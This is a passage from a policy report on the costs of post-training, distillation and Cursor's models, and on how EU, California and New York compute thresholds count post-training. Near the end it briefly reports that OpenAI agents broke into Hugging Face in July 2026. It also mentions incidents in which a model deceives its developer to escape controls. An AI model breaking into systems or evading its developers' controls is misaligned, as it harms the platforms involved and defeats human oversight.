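| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA (recalling facts) | 30.3 | 30.1 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preference, judged by a model) | 24.7 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek fixed this in later training stages with a few thousand conversational examples, more fine-tuning and more reinforcement learning. These stages made R1 usable as a product but barely changed what it could solve or recall. DeepSeek saved on human labour by using its own V3 model to judge the 66,000 pairs of answers that trained the reward model for helpfulness.

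MiniMax's M1 had a similar cost structure. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists M1's reinforcement learning at $530,000 for three weeks on 512 chips. But MiniMax had first continued pretraining an existing base model on 7.5 trillion tokens, about half as many as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

### How much R1 owed to its base model

DeepSeek's early attempts show that the $5.3 million of pretraining contributed a base model large enough for reinforcement learning to work well. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the team began with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, but reinforcement learning repeatedly failed to raise their AIME scores meaningfully. These models started repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. The team saw substantial gains only with models of 32, 230 and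 671 billion parameters.

A second comparison comes closer to holding post-training fixed. DeepSeek gave Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model from Alibaba, more than 10,000 steps of the same kind of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-32B uses all of its 32 billion parameters for every token, while V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion, so an attempt of a given length takes about the same compute on either model. The Qwen model reached 47.0% on AIME, and R1-Zero reached 77.9%. The training problems and length limits were not identical, so the base model may not account for the whole 31-point gap. Still, similar spending on reinforcement learning produced a much better result with the better base model, as in the chess experiments.

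A base model's training data matters as well as its size. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, and the resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version. The general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model had not improved. This agrees with Bansal and colleagues' finding that mathematical text in pretraining makes reinforcement learning work better.

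DeepSeek also chose that older Qwen model because it could not have learned from reasoning models' answers during pretraining. Qwen2-Math came out a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. V3, however, may have picked up knowledge indirectly from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it pretrained V3 only on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text, but it acknowledges that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. No one has measured how much of V3's ability, if any, came from those answers.

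### Passing R1's skill to smaller models

Reinforcement learning was an expensive way to improve the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. DeepSeek's cheaper method was ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which it applied to six open-weight models using 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
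| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The distilled 32-billion-parameter model beat the one trained by reinforcement learning on every test and came within eight points of R1 on AIME. The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, outscored GPT-4o by almost 20 points on competition mathematics but trailed it by about 16 points on both science questions and programming. Its mathematics score alone would therefore be a misleading measure of its overall ability. As with the imitators of 2023, distillation transferred some skills much better than others, but this time the skills that transferred well included solving hard problems.

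### Training on a thousand examples

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), a group mostly at Stanford and the University of Washington, asked how little data such a transfer needs. In *s1*, they fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. The run took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, which is about seven GPU-hours, or roughly $14 at $2 per GPU-hour.

They also used a trick called budget forcing to control how long the model reasons. When the model is about to stop, the program blocks the marker that ends its reasoning and adds the word "Wait", which often leads the model to recheck its work and correct a mistake. If the reasoning runs too long, the program inserts the end marker itself.

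| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the starting point | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 after fine-tuning | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| Qwen 32B distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

Fine-tuning added seven correct answers on the 30-problem AIME, and budget forcing added two more. The model scored higher than o1-preview on mathematics but almost 14 points lower on science.

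The $14 covers very little of what went into s1. Alibaba had already pretrained and post-trained the model s1 was built on, which solved 84% of the MATH-500 problems. The reasoning in the training examples came from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which scored 60% on AIME, one problem more than s1 with budget forcing. The team had Gemini answer 59,000 questions, dropped those that two Qwen models could already solve, and used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade answers and sort questions by subject before picking the final thousand. The expense lay in finding good examples rather than training on them. Picking a thousand at random, or only by length or variety, lowered the AIME score by about 30 points on average, while training on all 59,000 was not much better than training on the chosen thousand.

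Only 53.6% of the thousand worked solutions were correct by the team's own grading. The model is unlikely to have learned much mathematics from them, but it could have learned to work at length and check its steps. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the result as evidence that the ability to reason was already latent in the pretrained weights. That helps explain why a thousand examples did so much, but the table suggests it isn't the full explanation. A model of the same size trained on 800,000 examples scored 16 points higher on AIME. Those examples also came from a stronger teacher, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to having more of them.

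The group's follow-up model, s1.1, learned from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Gemini, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). R1's parameters are public, so developers can run it as a teacher on their own machines without permission from a company that keeps its models closed.

A developer who can't reuse a tested recipe also has to pay for the experiments to find one. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the training of a fully open model, also with 32 billion parameters. To choose just the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning, the team ran four candidates side by side, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. That took about 37,000 GPU-hours, or $74,000 at $2 an hour, more than 5,000 times the cost of s1's run. Reinforcement learning needed several more experiments, because there is less theory for predicting which settings will work for a given base model. Even so, pretraining took most of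 the GPU-hours. *Buy versus Build an LLM* puts the total cost of the closely related Olmo 3.1 at about $2.75 million, a rough guide to the cost of training a model of s1's size from scratch.

### Cursor's coding models

Cursor sells a program in which AI agents write and edit code. On 19 March 2026 it launched its own model, Composer 2, and called it "frontier-level" for coding. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that the launch post did not name the model Composer 2 was built on. Developers soon found the name of a Kimi model in Cursor's configuration. Kimi models come from Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory that releases its models' weights. In a reply that Willison (2026) quotes, Moonshot congratulated Cursor, confirmed that Kimi K2.5 was the foundation, and said that Cursor used it under an authorised commercial partnership.

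Cursor has since described its method. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, explains that the company continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a code-heavy data mix, then ran large-scale reinforcement learning in a close copy of the Cursor program. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the model's size as 1.04 trillion parameters, with 32 billion active for each token.

*Cursor's Composer 2 is built on Kimi K2 with RL fine-tuning* (TBPN Digest, 2026) reports that Cursor's Lee Robinson attributed a quarter of Composer 2's total training compute to the base model and the rest to Cursor's own training. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share at 85% for Composer 2.5, which was released in May on the same base. If both figures measure the same thing, Cursor's compute rose from 3 times that of the base model to 5.7 times in two months.

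Those are very different proportions from DeepSeek's 5%. For a sense of scale, suppose Moonshot had trained Kimi K2.5 on as much text as DeepSeek used for V3. The base would then have taken about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Cursor's work on Composer 2 about 8.5 × 10^24. At DeepSeek's pretraining cost per operation, that comes to $14 million, nearly 50 times the bill for R1's post-training. The true figure is probably higher because operations in reinforcement learning cost more. Cursor was a small developer only by comparison with companies like OpenAI. (Its large share of the compute also matters under laws that give duties to companies that modify models.)

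For that money, Cursor got a model that could compete in coding. Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 47.9 for Composer 1.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's independent coding-agent index and second on cost per task. Cursor doesn't have to match the leading models at law or medicine, so it could spend its whole budget on coding, which is what its customers pay for.

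Cursor nevertheless moved towards bigger base models as soon as it could. Rush reports that lowering the pretraining loss improved the results of later reinforcement learning, which gave the company its own evidence that a better base would help. In April it began working with SpaceXAI. 智东西's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹”* (2026) reports that in June chief executive Michael Truell described a new general-purpose model with 1.5 trillion parameters, trained from scratch on more than 100,000 GPUs. Moon's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) reports the first joint release in July. When SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August, Cursor (2026) said the deal would give it the compute to build stronger models.

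Cursor may have had other reasons for the change. A company that depends on another laboratory's base model cannot control when the next one arrives, and Cursor had just had an embarrassing week over the origin of its model. But Cursor had more experience than almost anyone at improving a borrowed base, and when it gained access to a very large number of chips, it used them for pretraining.

### Open-weight models and the part played by distillation

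Cursor's strategy depended on a strong base model being free to download, and how close small developers can get to the frontier depends largely on how far such models trail closed ones. In January 2025 the gap was small. R1 came out a month after the full o1 and scored higher on AIME (79.8% to 74.4%) but lower on GPQA Diamond (71.5% to 77.3%).

The leading open-weight model at the end of 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that it ranked first among open-weight models on an Artificial Analysis index on 3 December. The best closed models were still some months ahead. Ivanov found that open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that pace, a six-month lag would amount to about seven points, roughly half the gap between GPT-4o and o1.

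The lag may be this short because followers train their models on answers from the leaders' models. Anthropic has alleged that competitors distil its models on a large scale, but such allegations concern how many answers a company collected and offer little evidence of how much those answers improved its model. The experiments on R1 and s1 offer better evidence of the improvement, and they suggest that the size of the student model matters.

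Distillation can explain most of the gain in small models. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 26 points higher on AIME when trained on R1's answers than when trained with reinforcement learning alone, and at a much lower cost. Distillation is a weaker explanation for very large models. R1-Zero gained 62 points without imitating a teacher during its reinforcement learning, and R1 beat o1 on AIME, which is hard to explain by copying. A large laboratory can still save a lot by using a stronger model's answers, for instance to help a new model that would otherwise fail every attempt and learn nothing.

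Distillation would also tend to preserve a lag, because a teacher model has to exist before other models can be trained on its outputs. Neither s1 nor the distilled Qwen model matched its teacher on AIME. Distillation therefore helps explain why followers come close but stay behind. Cutting off access to closed models would probably slow followers, but less than one might expect, because they can also train on the outputs of each other's open-weight models, as s1 did when it turned to R1.

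### More expensive post-training, cheaper pretraining

In November 2026 Lambert, who leads Trillium Labs and has worked on open post-training since 2023, argued that complete post-training at the frontier is becoming too expensive for most organisations. The examples from 2025 had made post-training look affordable for almost anyone, and a company can still teach a model one skill cheaply. But a frontier model has to write code, search the web, use tools and hold a conversation, and it must be trained for all of these at once.

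Lambert cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together use their compute. Between early 2024 and late 2026, pretraining falls from 67% of the total to 7%, while post-training rises from 5% to 55%, though the figures for the later quarters are projections. If their combined compute grew tenfold over that period, which is a cautious guess, pretraining compute would stay about the same and post-training compute would grow 110-fold. A developer trying to match the leaders' post-training is therefore trying to keep up with the fastest-growing part of their compute use.

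Training on longer tasks takes more time. R1-Zero's run took 198 hours, or about eight days, for about 650 rounds of generating attempts, which is 18 minutes a round. If each round lasted 93 minutes, the median time for a software engineering attempt at Microsoft AI, generation would take six weeks. Real rounds would take even longer because they have to wait for slower attempts, unless the developer overlaps the rounds. Safety monitoring also uses compute. OpenAI put the overhead of monitoring its models' reasoning at about 20% of the inference compute it monitors.

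Post-training also takes more runs than it used to. DeepSeek and others now train specialist models and merge them, and each specialist goes through roughly the full older recipe. With one specialist for each of ten fields, a developer does ten post-training runs before the final one. Lambert thinks open developers can overcome this, but only with a lot of funding and commitment.

Pretraining may be getting cheaper. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, claims in its post *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) to have matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $500,000. It says a second run, ten times larger and costing about $4 million, beat every open base model it could test. Magic measured loss, where lower is better, in bits per byte of text to remove the effect of different tokenizers.

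| Held-out text | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Magic, about 10^23 FLOP | Magic, about 10^24 FLOP | Claimed saving in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.194 | 48× |
| Research papers | 0.404 | 0.407 | 0.383 | 45× |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.678 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 127× |

Magic ran these tests itself, in the subjects it prioritizes most. The test code includes its own codebase, and the company says it gives low priority to subjects such as local news and sport. The saving on research papers ranges from 21 times in mathematics to 120 times in computer science. DeepSeek built its model for a broader range of uses, so part of the difference probably comes from Magic's narrower choice of training text. The results cover only base models, and a low loss on code doesn't guarantee a good coding agent.

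The $500,000 is also the price of one run. Magic says its early attempts to scale up kept failing in many ways, and that the gain comes from dozens of changes to the model's design, training method and data. Another developer couldn't get the same result for $500,000 without knowing those changes.

If Magic's claim is even partly true, it fits with Lambert's. A small company could then afford to pretrain its own strong base model but not the post-training. Reinforcement learning achieves more with a better base model, so cheap pretraining would give every developer a reason to spend more on post-training, and those with the most chips could spend the most.

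Chinese laboratories' access to chips also depends on the law. According to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (*The Business Times*, November 2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it entirely loses access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. The company evidently doesn't expect more efficient training to make up for the lost chips. Any delay would also affect companies that build on its models, as Cursor did.

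## How compute-based laws count post-training

The European Union, California and New York impose extra duties on models above a fixed amount of training compute. When post-training took 1% or 2% as much compute as pretraining, it hardly mattered whether a law counted it. Some developers now use more compute for post-training than went into the base model, so the counting rules can decide whether the extra duties apply.

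### Why lawmakers chose compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that training compute is the best available measure for identifying models that deserve a regulator's attention. It correlates with what models can do, developers can estimate it early, and outsiders can check it. Epoch AI adds that it can be compared across companies. Benchmark scores, by contrast, are available only after a model exists, and developers can train models to score well on them.

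The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use compute partly because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that providers can work out fairly easily. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability, but the most suitable one for now.

Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk. In her view, the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale.

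Both sides accept that the proxy is imperfect, but they disagree about whether it is good enough to decide which models to examine. The answer depends partly on the size of post-training gains. Epoch AI's central estimate for the first reasoning models is a gain equivalent to ten times the training compute, and the Californian threshold is ten times the European one.

Post-training also weakens the practical advantages of compute thresholds. A developer plans a pretraining run as a single project, but may keep post-training the same base model for a year or more. Suppose it plans 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining and 10^24 of reinforcement learning, which stays under the European threshold of 10^25. A second round of reinforcement learning six months later, using 2 × 10^24, takes the total to 1.1 × 10^25, so the model crosses the threshold when customers are already using it. The Commission therefore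 expects providers who start below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute for as long as they develop the model.

Checking the total afterwards is harder too. One of the two methods the Commission suggests starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time they ran, H their peak speed and U their utilisation. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours. At a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP a second, that makes 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP if utilisation was 5%, and 7.2 × 10^22 if it was 20%. DeepSeek could measure its own utilisation, but an auditor who saw only the chip-hours would be left with a fourfold range. The Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30%.

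### What counts in the European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. The model's provider, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the European market, must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

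The Act allows for the presumption being wrong in either direction. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than its compute implies, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

Providers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including post-training. If they train on synthetic data that isn't public, they must also count the compute used to generate it, even for data they discarded. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100. But the guidelines exempt several large items, as a hypothetical model shows.

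| Use of compute | FLOP | Counted? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, including the model's attempts | 2 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Writing private synthetic text, most of it discarded | 2 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Training the larger model that wrote the text | 3 × 10^25 | No |
| Training a reward model | 10^23 | No |
| Experiments that failed | 2 × 10^25 | No |

The counted items add up to 1.1 × 10^25, just over the threshold, while the exempt ones add up to about 5 × 10^25. The Commission also exempts public synthetic data because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. If the developer published its synthetic text, the compute used to generate it would therefore be exempt, and the counted total would fall to 9 × 10^24, below the threshold.

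The exemption for teacher models matters most for the post-training methods of 2026. Suppose a developer pretrains a base model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, then trains ten specialist versions of it with 10^24 FLOP each. If it merges the specialists by averaging their parameters, the guidelines require it to count the training of all ten, for a total of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If it distils them into one model, they become teachers and their training doesn't count. If the distillation takes another 10^24 FLOP, the total is 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

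Exempting a teacher model's compute is reasonable when the developer cannot find out the figure. The s1 team, for example, trained its model on answers from Google's Gemini and had no way of knowing how much compute Google had used. But the exemption also covers a laboratory that knows the figure because it is distilling its own larger model.

### The one-third rule

The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification took more than a third as much compute as the original training. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that businesses making small modifications should not be "unduly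 burdened" with all the duties.

The limit is relative to the original model's training compute because training on a given amount of text takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. In effect, the limit depends on how much text the modifier trains on relative to the original developer. If the original developer pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier reaches the limit at about 5 trillion, far more than most fine-tuning uses.

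Suppose a company takes a base model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek's V3, and gives it the same reinforcement learning as R1-Zero. Epoch AI estimated that this training took a fifth as much compute as pretraining, so

limit = (3 × 10^24) / 3 = 10^24 FLOP

reinforcement learning = 0.2 × (3 × 10^24) = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

The company would use 60% of the compute the rule allows, but DeepSeek's own chip-hours suggest that figure is much too high. At 20% utilisation, they imply the training used only 7% of the limit. Either way, the company would not count as a provider, although Epoch AI reports that this training raised the model's score on a mathematics contest from 10% to 71%.

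The Commission's underlying test is whether a model's capabilities have changed significantly, and a 61-point gain seems to meet it. The guidelines are not binding and allow case-by-case decisions, so the Commission could still treat this company as a provider. But companies will plan around the compute threshold, which is a poor guide to how much reinforcement learning has changed a model.

Three details of the rule affect the result.

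For models below the systemic-risk threshold, the guidelines count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". Generating an attempt changes no parameters, so on a literal reading only the training on it counts. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If every attempt is used for training, a quarter of the compute is therefore not counted, and Epoch AI's figure of a fifth falls to 15%. If the company generates eight attempts for each one it trains on, 73% is not counted.

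The limit also depends on what the company knows about the base model. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original training compute, the Commission sets the limit for an ordinary general-purpose model at a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. This is a thirtieth of the limit in the worked case. The same reinforcement learning would then use 18 times the limit by Epoch AI's estimate, or about twice the limit if calculated from chip-hours at 20% utilisation. A developer that publishes its model's size and training data therefore makes it much easier for others to modify the model without taking on new duties.

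The rules also leave a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. A company could take a base model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and add 2 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. The addition is only 22% of the original compute, so the company does not become a provider, and the original developer's model remains below the threshold. This can happen with any base model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because adding a third to 7.5 × 10^24 gives exactly 10^25.

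When the Commission published the guidelines in July 2025, it expected few modifications to use a third of the original model's training compute and called the rule primarily forward-looking. Less than a year later, Cursor's own training of Composer 2 used, by the company's account, three times as much compute as the base model's training, or nine times the limit. If the base model took 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, as assumed in the previous section's rough calculation, the total of about 1.1 × 10^25 would also put Composer 2 slightly above the systemic-risk threshold. The base figure is so uncertain that the total could as easily be below it.

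The rule therefore applies to a company that trains another developer's model for as long as Cursor did, but not to one that repeats the first stage of reasoning training, which takes little compute and produces large gains. Even when the rule applies, the company has to document only its modification and the data used for it, not the whole model.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher. The law (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The definition explicitly includes reinforcement learning but does not mention synthetic data, teacher models or reward models.

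Because later training is added to the total, a model's compute count depends on which earlier model it was built from. Suppose a developer pretrains a base model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and spends 2 × 10^25 on each round of post-training. If every release builds on the one before, the totals are 7 × 10^25, 9 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26, and the third release is a frontier model. If every release starts from the base model instead, each total is 7 × 10^25. The two approaches could produce models of similar ability, though building on earlier rounds would probably give better ones.

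SB 53 is less clear when a second company does the later training. If a company adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP to an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^25, the result seems to be a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute on the model to pass the threshold. Under a literal reading, neither company meets that definition. A court might instead count the original run's compute toward the second company's total, since the definition of a frontier model includes it.

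SB 53's heavier duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework, describe their risk assessments when they release a frontier model, and send California summaries of the risks from using such models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents involving their frontier models within 15 days. The law only encourages such reports for models below the compute threshold.

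According to an analysis by the California Assembly, the legislature narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The changes included excluding models below the compute threshold and removing a provision that let the Attorney General make adjustments by regulation. The European Commission, by contrast, can change its threshold through secondary legislation as methods improve. The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, but it left that problem to a future law.

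An earlier bill from the California Legislature, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, treated fine-tuning separately. The bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a fine-tuned version of a regulated model if the fine-tuning passed a compute threshold and cost more than $10 million at market prices. A cost threshold partly corrects for the low utilisation of reinforcement learning. At the prices in the section on spending, $10 million buys about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP at 25% utilisation but only 0.9 × 10^24 at 5%. Even so, R1's post-training cost $294,000, far below the bill's $10 million threshold.

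*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) reports that SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as combining transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold as SB 53, 10^26 FLOP, according to 凤凰网.

California may go further. A state report recommended in November 2026 baseline standards for all AI companies, mandatory independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are only recommendations, and SB 53's threshold was still 10^26 operations in early December.

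### Claude models below the Californian threshold

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company uses to train its models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them much less. The models below that threshold include some that advanced the frontier, according to the statement as quoted by a commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion.

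Whether this figure includes post-training matters a great deal for the law. backslashN reports that McCandlish later confirmed that it does. 凤凰网's account of Kaplan's post from the same day lists reinforcement learning, experiments and synthetic data as work that still needs enormous amounts of compute. Both can be true if McCandlish's figure covers the reinforcement learning that went into each released model and Kaplan was describing all of the laboratory's compute use.

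If the figure includes post-training, Anthropic's total is close to the one that SB 53 uses, and most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models in California. The law still applies to Anthropic, because one model above the threshold is enough to make it a frontier developer, and its revenue is far above $500 million. Vladimir Nesov, an outsider replying to backslashN, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models took more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 as well, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 took less. If he is right, Anthropic has different duties for the two groups of models.

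| Duty under SB 53 | Claude model above 10^26 FLOP | Claude model below 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the published safety framework | Required | Not required |
| Publish a transparency report at release | Required | Not required |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Required | Not required |
| Report critical safety incidents | Required | Encouraged |

Anthropic can voluntarily apply its framework to every model, and large developers had such frameworks before SB 53 required them. But the legislature passed the law because it found voluntary reporting inconsistent and insufficient.

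According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without a single training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did not limit its own pace of research, because better methods now drive most of the progress. Such a company would have no frontier model in the legal sense, so none of the duties in the table would apply to it, however much it earned or spent on compute. A threshold for single runs also leaves out the experiments that take up most of a laboratory's research compute.

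In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to IT之家, McCandlish also thinks that relying on the compute threshold alone left this incident outside the rules. SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident may be another reason. It generally requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its own developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurt no one might not qualify, whatever the model's training compute.

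Since June 2026 Anthropic has argued for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Anthropic's argument deserves somewhat more credence if the rule would burden it more than its competitors, but outsiders can't check the efficiency comparison because other laboratories keep their training compute secret.

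### Where compute and capability come apart

Anthropic's statement is a concrete example of a problem that writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind described in 2025. They gave three reasons why training compute was becoming a worse guide to capability.

Some training operations improve a model much more per FLOP than others, so a model below a compute threshold can be more capable than one above it. Suppose model X has 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and no reasoning training, while model Y has 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining and 8 × 10^23 FLOP of reasoning training. X is above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and Y, with a total of 8.8 × 10^24, is below it. If reasoning training is worth a threefold increase in pretraining compute, as Epoch AI estimated for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its extended thinking, Y performs like a model with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining, twice as much as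 X.

Counting each operation of reinforcement learning as several operations of pretraining would not solve this, because the right weight changes. Khatri and colleagues found that returns to reinforcement learning shrink as a run approaches its performance ceiling, so a weight that suited the reasoning models of 2024 would greatly exaggerate the effect of a very large run in 2026. The comparison between X and Y also holds only for tasks that reasoning training helps, and X may well know more facts.

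The second problem is that the rules leave out some of the compute used to develop a model. Epoch AI and its co-authors give distillation, synthetic data and reward models as examples. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models partly on the outputs of a much larger model called Behemoth, so a count of the smaller models' own training compute misses the compute used to train Behemoth. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. Moonshot used models to build training environments for Kimi K2, including the tools, tasks and grading rules, and it is hard to say how much of that work belongs in the total.

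The European guidelines, published in the same year, count the compute used to generate private synthetic data but exempt the compute used to train teachers and reward models. SB 53 does not address any of the three. Some exemptions are reasonable, since a count that included every model that ever influenced another would be impossible to audit. But they let a developer lower its total by moving work into exempt categories, and it might do so for ordinary technical reasons, without intending to avoid the law. For instance, it might distill a large model into a small one to make answers cheaper to serve.

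The third problem is that tools and other software can make a model more capable after training ends, without adding to its training compute. OpenAI's o3 did much better with tools than without them, and Anthropic's Claude Code, a program that gives Claude access to files and other software, makes the model far more useful to programmers. Many of the prompting and search techniques in the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues also improve performance without adding training compute. Counting post-training more carefully would not solve this problem, because a threshold for the model alone cannot reflect what other people will build around it.

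Epoch AI and its co-authors distinguish these problems from ordinary progress in pretraining. A regulator could lower the threshold on a schedule if pretraining merely became more efficient each year, but nobody knows what the new threshold should be when developers change the kinds of training they use.

### Thresholds as a filter

Supporters of compute thresholds have a good answer to much of this. A threshold only has to pick out the models that regulators should look at more closely. Tests can then measure what those models can do, so the threshold doesn't have to predict it. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as an initial filter and say that thresholds alone should not determine which safety measures a developer takes. Epoch AI also expects new frontier capabilities to keep appearing among the models with the most compute. On this view, it does little harm if a model turns out weaker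 than its compute suggests, because an evaluation will show that.

The answer works less well for models that fall below the compute threshold. A filter that selects too many models wastes some effort, but if it misses a dangerous one, the evaluation that would have revealed the danger may never happen. Post-training mostly causes misses, because it adds a lot of capability for little compute.

The EU's rules are less vulnerable to such errors than California's. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, including after an alert from its scientific panel, so compute is the usual criterion for applying the stricter rules but not the only one. The Commission still has to notice the model, which is hard if the provider has no duty to notify anyone. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and its definition of a frontier model has no comparable provision for models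 below it. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, as some of Anthropic's may have been, is presumed to pose a systemic risk in the EU but is not a frontier model in California.

The usefulness of a compute threshold depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. backslashN worries that if frontier models need less than 10^26 FLOP, international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters will fail, because groups with much smaller clusters could soon train dangerous models. Nesov replies that this is true only if the dangerous abilities appear below that level. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the methods developed since then cut the requirement threefold, a model of the same ability would still need about 10^26. Both of Nesov's numbers are guesses, but if they are right, such a model would now be at about California's threshold, and the next improvement in training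 would take it below.

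## Proposals to replace or repair compute thresholds

A legislature that wants its rules to account for post-training can count compute differently or measure something else, such as pretraining loss, the finished model's capabilities, or the company's size. The choice affects how laboratories train their models, because a company that wants to stay under a limit will look for improvements the limit doesn't cover.

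### Different ways of counting compute

A regulator could keep the threshold but give each operation of reinforcement learning more weight:

weighted compute = pretraining + w × reinforcement learning

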